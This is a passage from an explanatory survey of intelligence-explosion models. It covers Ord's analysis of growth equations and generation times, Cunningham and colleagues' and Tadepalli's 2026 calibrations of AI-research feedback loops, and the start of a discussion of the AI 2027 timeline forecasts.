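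Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute probably won't block the early stages of an explosion. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude within a year without new hardware. He chose the range for σ by judging how fast research could go, rather than by fitting it to data. The two ends of the range give different results fairly early, since a thousand times as much labour, with equal weights, raises research effort 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and 32-fold if it is 1.

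### Experiments that could measure σ

Randomly chosen compute budgets would create the variation that past data lack. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how well algorithms developed in small runs carry over to large ones. They would measure how much software progress comes from better training data, because a large share would make a software explosion less likely.

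Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomize both labour and experimental compute across teams, which would be expensive. A cheaper version uses AI agents in place of human researchers. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

The survey would probably not settle the matter, because few managers could tell a 33 percent gain from a 46 percent gain. AI agents allow much larger changes, since an experimenter can run a hundred times as many agents on the same experimental budget.

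*RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which an AI agent does research on a fixed budget. The agent decides how to divide the budget between generating data, training models and evaluating them. An experimenter can change only the budget to see how the agent's results depend on compute. Measuring σ would also require changing the amount of AI labour separately.

Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will resolve the whole dispute, because people may still interpret the results using a flawed model. Testing whether an algorithm developed in small experiments works at the frontier also requires a training run of frontier size, which few organizations can afford.

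## Ord's analysis of the growth equation (2026)

Modellers tend to use the same equation, in which progress is proportional to a power of A, even when they disagree about chips, retraining and the returns to research. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, asked how much of the case for an explosion comes from choosing this equation. He analyses only the mathematics of feedback loops and does not estimate any parameters.

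When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the standard equation becomes

dA/dt = k · A^p, with p = 1 + λ − β

where k is a constant. Ord writes this exponent as r, the letter that other modellers use for the returns to research, λ/β. To keep them apart, the exponent is called Ord's exponent here and has the symbol p. With λ = 1 and β = 0.75, for example, r is 1.33 and Ord's exponent is 1.25. The dividing line is 1 for both.

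### A date for infinity

Ord replaces the power with an unspecified function, so that dA/dt = f(A). At speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times for the whole climb from the starting level A₀ gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, A passes every finite level before the date t*, so the curve has a vertical asymptote, also called a singularity. If the integral is infinite, A may grow without limit but stays finite at every date. Ord calls a finite integral the blow-up condition, and adds that f(A) must stay above zero as A rises, or growth stops.

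With a power law, the integral equals 1/((p−1) · g), where g is the initial growth rate. This is finite whenever p is above 1, so any power law that gives faster-than-exponential growth also gives an asymptote. With p = 1.25 and growth starting at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year, A becomes infinite after four years. This is why modellers sometimes treat faster-than-exponential growth and an asymptote as the same outcome. In the power-law model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lasting acceleration and infinity in finite time occur under the same condition.

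Other functions separate them. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another. Progress is then proportional to A · log A. The table starts with 1,000 researchers and the same initial growth rate of 100 percent a year.

| Gain in A | Years if f(A) is proportional to A | A · log A | A^1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
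| Thousandfold | 6.9 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Millionfold | 13.8 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| Trillionfold | 27.6 | 11.1 | 4.0 |
| 10^100-fold | 230 | 24 | 4.0 |
| Infinite | never | never | 4 |

In the middle column, the number of zeros in A doubles every 4.8 years, from three to six to twelve. This doubly exponential growth eventually overtakes any exponential, but A never becomes infinite at a finite date, because the integral of 1/(A · log A) is log(log A), which has no upper limit. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) had already distinguished growth that becomes infinite at a finite date from growth that is only faster than exponential.

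Ord admits that few functions behave like this. Replacing log A with (log A)^1.01 restores the asymptote, and any duplication of effort or exhaustion of easy ideas could push growth below this narrow band. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had argued for A · log A in 2003, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord considers the form plausible, but would treat it as a minor case if improvements fed back into research instantly.

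### Generation time

A better training method helps with research only after somebody has used it to train a model. Until then, the developer has to work with the AI it already has. Ord calls the time for one pass through this feedback loop the generation time.

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, continuous feedback makes A infinite after one year. If each generation instead takes a year and adds A² to A, then A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and more than ten trillion after six. A stays finite because only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. A larger gain per generation wouldn't change this.

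An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord's singularity theorem states that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains in A add up to an infinite one.

The usual example of shrinking generations comes from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. He imagined artificial computer scientists who improve the computers they run on. In Ord's simplified version, each doubling of computing speed doubles the speed of these researchers, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next take one year, half a year and so on, for a total of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years.

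| Generation time, with A doubling each generation | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to a millionfold gain | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 years | 20 | 40 | never |
| Halves every time, without limit | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Halves until it reaches 3 months | 5.3 | 7.8 | never |

In the middle row, the twentieth generation lasts two minutes. In those two minutes, researchers would have to design, build and install a computer twice as fast, and then do it again in one minute.

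Under the theorem, A can have an asymptote even if the gains are very small, as long as the generation times have a finite sum. If the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, the sum is infinite, and A never becomes infinite however much each generation adds. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the sum is finite, and A becomes infinite even if the nth gain is only 1/n. That asymptote is about 101 years away, however, so an asymptote doesn't by itself imply fast growth.

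Doubling time, which most takeoff models report, can mislead here. In the example with f(A) = A² and yearly generations, A multiplies by 43 in the fourth year and by about 1,800 in the fifth, so its doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at a year. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Doublings can be that fast even if training takes three months, as long as a single new model brings several at once. But doubling times can't shrink all the way to zero unless training time does too. Davidson and Houlden answer the retraining objection by saying that developers can shorten training runs as progress speeds up, which amounts to assuming that generation times keep falling.

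### A floor under the loop

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that improve AI take anywhere from seconds (rewriting the software around a model) to months (developing a better training method) to decades (developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines). The shortest loops improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the rest stays the same. This is a judgment, since Ord has no measurements of how much progress comes from each loop. The judgment matters because a floor of a few seconds on generation times would rule out an asymptote but would hardly slow progress.

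*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar limit by another route, modeling gains in AI capability that raise research productivity only after a delay. It defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use, which compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. If the number is 2 and the development cycle takes six months, a small extra gain can double at most once every six months, and only a shorter cycle can raise that limit, however much research a company adds.

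Trammell explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) why a larger workforce might not shorten the cycle. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them in sequence. In AI research, more chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment requires something like a faster chip.

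Trammell's model adds "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing research among many workers and combining their results. If these tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard forecast still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising, so r could be above 1 without an explosion.

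### Fast growth without an asymptote

A floor on the generation time removes the asymptote, but growth can still be extreme. In the table's last row, A multiplies by 16 every year once the generation time reaches three months. If an explosion happens, Ord expects it to go through phases like these. Growth is exponential while people do the research and becomes faster than exponential as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as A approaches a ceiling.

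Measured acceleration therefore isn't a sign of an approaching asymptote. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, a power-law modeller would infer that it would become infinite at a finite date. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would be about 310 times as large after a year and would never become infinite.

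According to the summary of an interview by Wiblin (2026), Ord thinks that automating AI research probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But he doesn't think the danger depends on whether progress keeps accelerating. If automation made progress ten times as fast and never accelerated it again, each year would still bring ten years of advances at the old pace.

The result changes what some published forecasts mean more than how urgent they are. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which fully automating software research, and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. The result implies that something missing from the equations must take over within those six years. The theorem doesn't determine whether that happens after a tenfold gain or a billionfold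 one.

### More labour or more intelligence

In most of these models, a higher A means more AI researchers, each as able as before. Ord points out that this describes an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a "labour explosion", and not the intelligence explosion in Good's argument. He treats the result as something like a lower bound, because a developer could also spend research effort on making the AI more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more. It is a lower bound only if the rest of the model holds, including the assumption that enough equally able researchers could do any task.

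If A measures the efficiency of training, a higher A produces a better model rather than more copies. Chan and colleagues report that modellers usually handle this by assuming that effective research labour still rises in proportion to A, and they call this assumption "potentially questionable". Existing estimates of r for AI research nonetheless use training efficiency, and nobody knows whether the returns would be similar for running costs.

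Modelling intelligence directly would require a scale for it, and the choice of scale can change the apparent shape of growth. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. But Elo is logarithmic in the odds of winning, so the same improvement is roughly exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Asymptotes are less sensitive to the choice of scale, because when a quantity becomes infinite, its logarithm does too.

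Some measures can become infinite even though the ability they measure is limited. An AI that stops making mistakes on a set of tasks has an infinite average time between failures, but its success rate has only reached 100 percent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Even with unlimited efficiency, performance might stall in fields without automatically checkable answers, because much recent progress comes from training on problems that have them.

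### Fitting a limited range

Defenders of the power law can reply that it doesn't need to hold all the way to infinity, and Ord largely agrees. Exponential growth describes the early spread of a population well, even though every population eventually runs out of room. Similarly, a power law with an exponent above 1 might hold for only a few years and still cover many factors of ten in A. It is useful if it predicts those years better than an exponential and explains why progress is accelerating.

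Solomonoff took this view in 1985. In his equations, with spending of ten million dollars a year, the research community became infinite about 11 years after artificial computer scientists matched the human ones. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within those 11 years.

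The defence works for models that include limits on growth, such as Davidson and Houlden's, which has a ceiling and falling returns. Their forecast covers a single year and doesn't depend on an asymptote. The defence works less well for models whose exponent is fitted to past data and held constant far beyond it. With a power law and p = 1.25, one percent more A speeds up progress by 1.25 percent at every level of A. With A · log A, the figure is 1.14 percent at a thousand researchers, 1.07 at a million and 1.04 at a trillion. It is always above 1, so a modeller who measured it at any point and assumed a power law would wrongly predict an asymptote.

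For this reason Ord treats a measured elasticity above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion. He also wants to know how the elasticity has been changing, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. Developers already know their current generation times, and Ord suggests that a rule could require leading developers to report them, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

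## Two calibrations from 2026: Cunningham and colleagues, and Tadepalli

Ord wanted forecasters to know how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research, and whether the feedback is getting stronger. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 try to measure this with published data. In September, Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, estimated how strong the feedback already was. In his October paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked whether recent rates of progress would be enough for a software intelligence explosion.

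### A graph of feedback loops

Two of the nine economists explain in a note published by METR (2026) that they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI's abilities to the improvement of AI, and others only for AI that improves itself without human help. The paper instead examines how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

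Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a graph. Each node is a quantity, such as algorithmic efficiency A or AI capability C. Each arrow means that one quantity helps to produce another, and the strength of the arrow is an elasticity. In their baseline model, two loops lead from A back to the speed at which A improves:

- Existing methods make new ones easier or harder to find. This is the exponent 1−β in the standard equation.
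- Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose 1 percent more efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, and 1 percent more capability raises the speed of discovery by 0.3 percent. The core loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the other loop has a strength of 0.2, the total is 0.8, so a 1 percent gain in A speeds up discovery by only 0.8 percent and the growth rate of A falls. Progress accelerates by itself if the total exceeds 1.

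Because the elasticities multiply, one weak arrow is enough to break a loop. Shortages of human judgement, experimental compute or training data would each weaken a particular arrow. The method also avoids a problem that Whitfill and Wu faced, because it needs only the present strength of each arrow, not a formula for how staff and compute combine. However, a measurement made today may not hold for long.

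The paper illustrates a weakening arrow with an AI that can improve only part of training. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute for that step by a factor of ten, the total falls to 55 percent of what it was. A hundredfold cut would lower it only to 50.5 percent. The early gains would look like the start of an explosion, but efficiency can never more than double this way. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely, because AI should help most where answers are easy to check, as in making a model run faster, and least with tasks like designing a new architecture.

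### Three numbers to multiply

To connect the graph to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers into a single quantity, research effort R. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then becomes

(return to research) × (elasticity of R to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

They estimate the return to research, r, from past data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, by the growth rate of research effort, g_R. To find g_R, they assume that companies spend their money efficiently, so that each input's share of the budget equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. For example, if a company spends 40 percent of its budget on staff and 60 percent on experiments, and staff grows by 50 percent a year and experiments by 100 percent, its research effort grows by 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100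 = 80 percent a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third every year, so efficiency triples. The staff of leading laboratories has also roughly tripled each year, and so has the supply of AI chips. Since both inputs grow at the same rate, the unknown budget shares don't matter, and

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

This leaves out the compute that runs AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues guess that this share of spending is still small.

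They estimate the elasticity of capability to efficiency with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across AI models, the index rises by 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or by 4.5 points when it doubles. They assume that the same proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency would raise the index by the same amount. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest algorithmic gains need large training runs, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

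That leaves the effect of more capable AI on research effort, and for this there is almost no evidence. Cunningham and colleagues therefore turn the condition around and ask how large the effect would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

Each additional index point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

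### Nine percent so far

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time studies had not shown that AI helped engineers at all, and one influential trial by METR found that it slowed experienced developers down. In 2026 Anthropic's technical staff, surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this gives

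ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9 percent a point. To meet the 15 percent threshold over the whole period, research effort would have had to rise about twelvefold. Multiplying the three numbers together (1 × 0.087 × 6.5) gives a loop strength of 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high. The figure is the staff's own impression, and faster staff don't speed up research in proportion, because labour is only one input. METR (2026) notes that its own survey of technical workers found about a twofold gain, which would mean 4 percent per point. Only 4 of 18 respondents at Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise in the code its engineers merged, but METR points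 out that lines of code are hard to convert into research productivity.

The full title of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the writer would then "radically shorten" their timelines. The post disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall AI progress would take roughly ten times the uplift Anthropic had observed. The writer guesses that people working five times as fast would be enough. So even if everyone accepted the fourfold figure, its effect on the pace of research would still be disputed.

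The 9 percent is also an average over all 16 points, while the condition depends on the gain from the latest step. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points, each of those points brought 17 percent, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was twofold and also came in the last 8 points, each brought 9 percent. We can't distinguish these cases using the survey.

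Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which compares AI's research decisions with people's, also provides evidence that the loop is strengthening. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for the Claude models of 2025.

METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train quickly. Human contributors need about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 percent speedup. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. More AI labour of the same quality may therefore add little once the easy improvements have been found, at least on a problem that people have already worked on extensively.

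Budgets offer another way to estimate the missing number. Older estimates of how far longer thinking can replace a better model imply that one index point is worth as much as running 16 to 35 percent more AI researchers. If companies spend efficiently, the effect on total research effort is this gain multiplied by the share of the research budget that pays for running AI, a share no laboratory publishes. It would have to be about half to reach the threshold under the most favourable estimate, and even the whole budget would fall slightly short under the least favourable.

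### How firm the threshold is

The 15 percent figure depends on the return to research being exactly 1, and therefore on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Epoch AI reports that almost all the evidence points to very fast software progress, possibly tenfold a year or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to an order of magnitude. The table uses the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collect from earlier work and still assumes that research effort triples every year.

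| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it measures | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small runs | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, largest runs | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training, past language models | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All software improvements | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | All software improvements, higher estimate | 2.10 | 7% |

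With the highest estimate, the observed 9 percent would already be more than enough, so the conclusion that AI is not yet accelerating itself holds for most of the published growth rates but not all. The METR note describes the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. It identifies the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link, and its two writers "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

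### Narrow and broad capabilities

The core loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, and such AI may not be as good at other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which feeds back into research, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for accelerating algorithmic progress, so that progress could accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy.

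Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how its gains from better algorithms change over time. If each doubling of efficiency adds ten points to some measure of broad ability at first, then five, then two, that measure could rise at a steady or slowing rate even as the doublings come faster. This might happen if broad skills need data that can only be gathered slowly, through experience in the world. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, because computers already outperform people on many well-defined optimization problems.

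Software, games and mathematics would then move fast, because an AI can check its own answers there, while messier work lagged behind. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this clean division is a strong simplification. For instance, a narrow system optimized for a benchmark might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would improve broad ability too. Their calibration ignores the division and measures capability with a single index, which might rise quickly because of gains on easily checked benchmarks.

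### Loops through the rest of the economy

Better AI also earns money to buy more chips. To include such loops, Cunningham and colleagues build on the innovation-network model that Davidson and colleagues published in April 2026. In that model, progress in each of several research sectors, such as software and chips, aids research in the others, and higher output funds more research in all of them.

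Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can sustain it together. Suppose that 1 percent better software speeds up software research by 0.6 percent and chip research by 0.5 percent, and that 1 percent better chips speed up chip research by 0.6 percent and software research by 0.5 percent. Neither sector could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 percent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, which is above 1, so both accelerate. For larger networks, the corresponding number is the dominant eigenvalue of the table of elasticities, which measures the combined strength of all the loops.

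Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the condition is surprisingly easy to meet. Automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research matters about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary production, because past returns to chip research have been so high. These figures depend on the assumption that tasks never become bottlenecks, though the economists believe that bottlenecks are important. They argue that automation can overcome the bottlenecks if it spreads to new tasks fast enough, but warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth.

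Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration because these work more slowly than software research. Including them would lower the 15 percent threshold. They also point out that such a loop need not involve the output of the whole economy. A single AI company that buys more chips with its revenue already has one.

### Better researchers and more of them

The standard equation measures research effort in one unit, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In Tadepalli's example, the equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides AI research into many tasks, much as GATE and Davidson's 2023 model divide the economy.

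AI progress then has two parts, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute delivers on those tasks, and it rises when AI does them better or with less compute. The stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed, and tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 taken from GATE.

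The table uses Tadepalli's formula to calculate total research effort as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone. The columns show how much AI labour the chips supply relative to the human staff.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 times the human labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 354 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | 39,500 |

Across the top row, only efficiency improves. AI labour becomes ten thousand times more plentiful, but research hardly speeds up, for the same reason as in GATE. Down the left-hand column, only capability improves. AI learns to do nearly everything, but the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and total effort can't exceed the sum of human and AI labour. Research effort becomes very large only when both efficiency and capability improve.

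Each part has its own return, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1, because the lower one determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. The efficiency return is r, applied to the amount of AI labour the chips supply. The capability return is the same ratio applied to the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research effort.

### Efficiency at 1.07

For the growth of efficiency, Tadepalli needs the fall in the compute required to run an AI at a fixed level of performance, not to train one. The estimate closest to the target comes from the falling prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on a test of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it gives a growth rate of 1.17 a year in logarithms, or 3.2 times. Tadepalli gives this estimate half of the weight and divides the rest equally among three estimates from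 training, which are 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09:

½ × 1.17 + ⅙ × (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09) = 0.92

Research input is the growth in staff at the leading laboratories since late 2022, at 0.86 a year. The efficiency return is therefore

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

so a doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, when 2 times would be just enough. The price data alone would have given 1.36, and the lowest of the training estimates 0.10.

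### Capability at 3.45

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli therefore infers the share of research work that AI can do from METR's time horizon, assuming that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. This requires an estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks, which comes from the 96 tasks in METR's test suite that have human timings. Among tasks longer than four hours, the amount of work in tasks above a given length falls by about 60 percent each time that length doubles. Each doubling of the horizon in that range therefore automates about 60 percent of the remaining work.

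The capability return combines five numbers:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Growth of the time horizon, from a doubling every 131 days since 2023 | 1.93 a year |
| Share of that growth due to software rather than more compute | 0.46 |
| Tail index, which sets how quickly work thins out as tasks get longer | 1.31 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 |
| Growth of research input | 0.86 a year |

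The software share comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which assumes that the horizon grows in proportion to compute. Algorithms contributed 1.27 a year to the growth of effective compute and chips 1.50, and 1.27 is 46 percent of the total. Multiplying the first three inputs gives the rate at which the human-only share of research shrinks. Dividing by (1−σ) and by the growth of research input gives

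(1.93 × 0.46 × 1.31) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

or 3.47 with these rounded inputs. Capability seems to have room to spare. Setting the tail index to the bottom of its range (0.52) would still leave a return of 1.4, and so would setting σ to zero. Only both together would push it below 1.

The inputs are weaker than this margin suggests. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5, so the formula extrapolates far beyond a small number of long tasks. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. If the difficult part of research is choosing what to work on, task length may be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. A narrow acceleration like the one Cunningham and colleagues describe could lengthen the measured horizon without automating that choice.

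### Half of 200,000 draws

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from ranges meant to cover the published evidence, and repeated this 200,000 times.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49 percent is the share of draws from chosen ranges that produced an explosion. Tadepalli writes that it "is not the probability" of one, and the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. The efficiency return has a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and the capability return from 0.60 to 8.22, so either could fall short. A sturdier result is that the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws.

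To find which input matters most, Tadepalli used variance-based sensitivity analysis, which estimates, for each input, how much of the variation in the outcome would disappear on average if that input were known exactly and the others stayed uncertain. This improves on Davidson's 2023 test, which varied one input at a time.

| Input | Share of the uncertainty it would remove |
|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 45% |
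| Growth of research input | 11% |
| Tail index | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 2% |
| Software share of horizon growth | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon | 0% |

Learning the last five together would remove 24 percent, more than the sum of their separate shares, because some of them matter only in combination. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest growth did.

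The model leaves out experimental compute, so the ranking does too. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates were so far apart that an analysis including experimental compute would probably attribute a smaller share of the uncertainty to efficiency.

The range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02, also understates the disagreement among its sources. Tadepalli set its width from the average uncertainty each source reports, not from the distance between the sources. The lowest estimate, 0.09, had a sixth of the weight in the average, but it is so far below the range that the simulation effectively excludes it. If that estimate is right, the model produces no explosion, whatever the other inputs are.

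Tadepalli's policy advice follows from the same calculation. Since the lower return decides the outcome, a government that wanted to prevent an explosion could concentrate on efficiency, where a cut of about 6 percent would bring the return from 1.07 down to 1. This advice depends on efficiency having the lower return, as it does in most draws. The 6 percent figure means little because the interval around 1.07 runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

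### A trend inside the mechanism

The two results are compatible because they describe different times. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is at about half strength (0.56) now, when people still do much of the research. Tadepalli calculates that it would approach 1.07, about the threshold, after AI had taken over nearly all of the tasks, if each growth rate kept its present relation to research input.

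Both papers obtain their returns by dividing one past growth rate by another. The equations determine which trends to divide and what value the ratio must exceed, but the ratio's actual value comes from the trends. This improves on Davidson's thresholds, which described AI systems that nobody had built. But the forecast can be wrong if the trends contain errors or if conditions change in a way that breaks them.

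Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives the true return only while growth is steady. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, so the true return is 1, and that the growth rate of research effort suddenly doubles. In the standard equation, the growth rate of efficiency then grows at the rate λ · g_R − β · g_A, so it catches up only gradually. The ratio would be 0.5 immediately after the change, 0.75 after six months and 0.9 after a year. If AI labour has recently made research effort grow much faster, as OpenAI's hundredfold figure suggests, a ratio calculated from 2026 data would be too low. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the return when growth is not steady as one of their next steps.

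The ratio also depends on what counts as research input. Cunningham and colleagues count staff and experimental compute, which gives a growth rate of 1.10 a year, while Tadepalli's baseline counts only staff, which gives 0.86. Using 1.10 would lower Tadepalli's efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.84, and using 0.86 would lower Cunningham and colleagues' threshold from 15 to 12 percent per point. Tadepalli's data also cover mismatched periods, with staff growth measured from late 2022 and prices only from April 2024 to November 2025.

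Tadepalli makes more assumptions, including ones about the tail of task lengths and a constant relation between technology and capability, which make it possible to use historical data. Cunningham and colleagues assume less about how research works, so they depend on a direct measurement of AI's effect on research, which nobody has yet made well.

### Data the laboratories could release

Laboratories hold most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues include a wish list, which asks mainly for:

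- the training compute of models released since 2024, to measure how fast efficiency grows;
- research spending divided among staff, data, experiments and the running of AI researchers, and how each has changed;
- staff numbers by seniority, with researchers counted separately from engineers;
- randomized trials of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' output;
- the share of technical advances that AI produces, and its results when it works alone on real training problems.

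Tadepalli most wants to measure how fast frontier models are getting cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, and how that rate responds to research effort. Better data on tasks would also help. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, which is almost exactly the data needed to estimate the capability return. But it published only totals, so Tadepalli had to use time horizons instead.

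Several of these requests also appear in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes 14 measures that companies could track. The paper describes headcount, the distribution of compute and capital's share of research spending as relatively easy to collect. Because companies may regard such figures as commercially sensitive, it suggests that governments collect some of them in confidence and perhaps publish industry-wide totals.

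Totals would suit the balanced-growth method reasonably well, since it needs only growth rates and budget shares. They would be less useful for estimating the effect of capability on research, which may differ a good deal between companies. Laboratories have so far often left out the one figure that would make their data usable. For example, OpenAI reported a hundredfold increase without giving the starting share, so the rise could have begun at a thousandth of a percent of research compute or at half a percent.

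## The AI 2027 forecasts and titotal's critique (2025)

Tadepalli used METR's time horizon to infer how much AI research machines can do. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had already used it in April 2025 to estimate when takeoff would begin. The group's scenario, *AI 2027*, is a month-by-month story in which AI matches the best human coders in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by that December. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. One of the scenario's several research supplements models when takeoff starts, and another models how long it lasts.

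### Dating the superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that handles any coding task in AI research as well as the company's best engineer and 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5 percent of its compute. People may still have to choose the experiments.

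Their simpler method, time-horizon extension, continues METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. It defines the horizon as the task length at which an AI succeeds 80 percent of the time, instead of the usual 50 percent.

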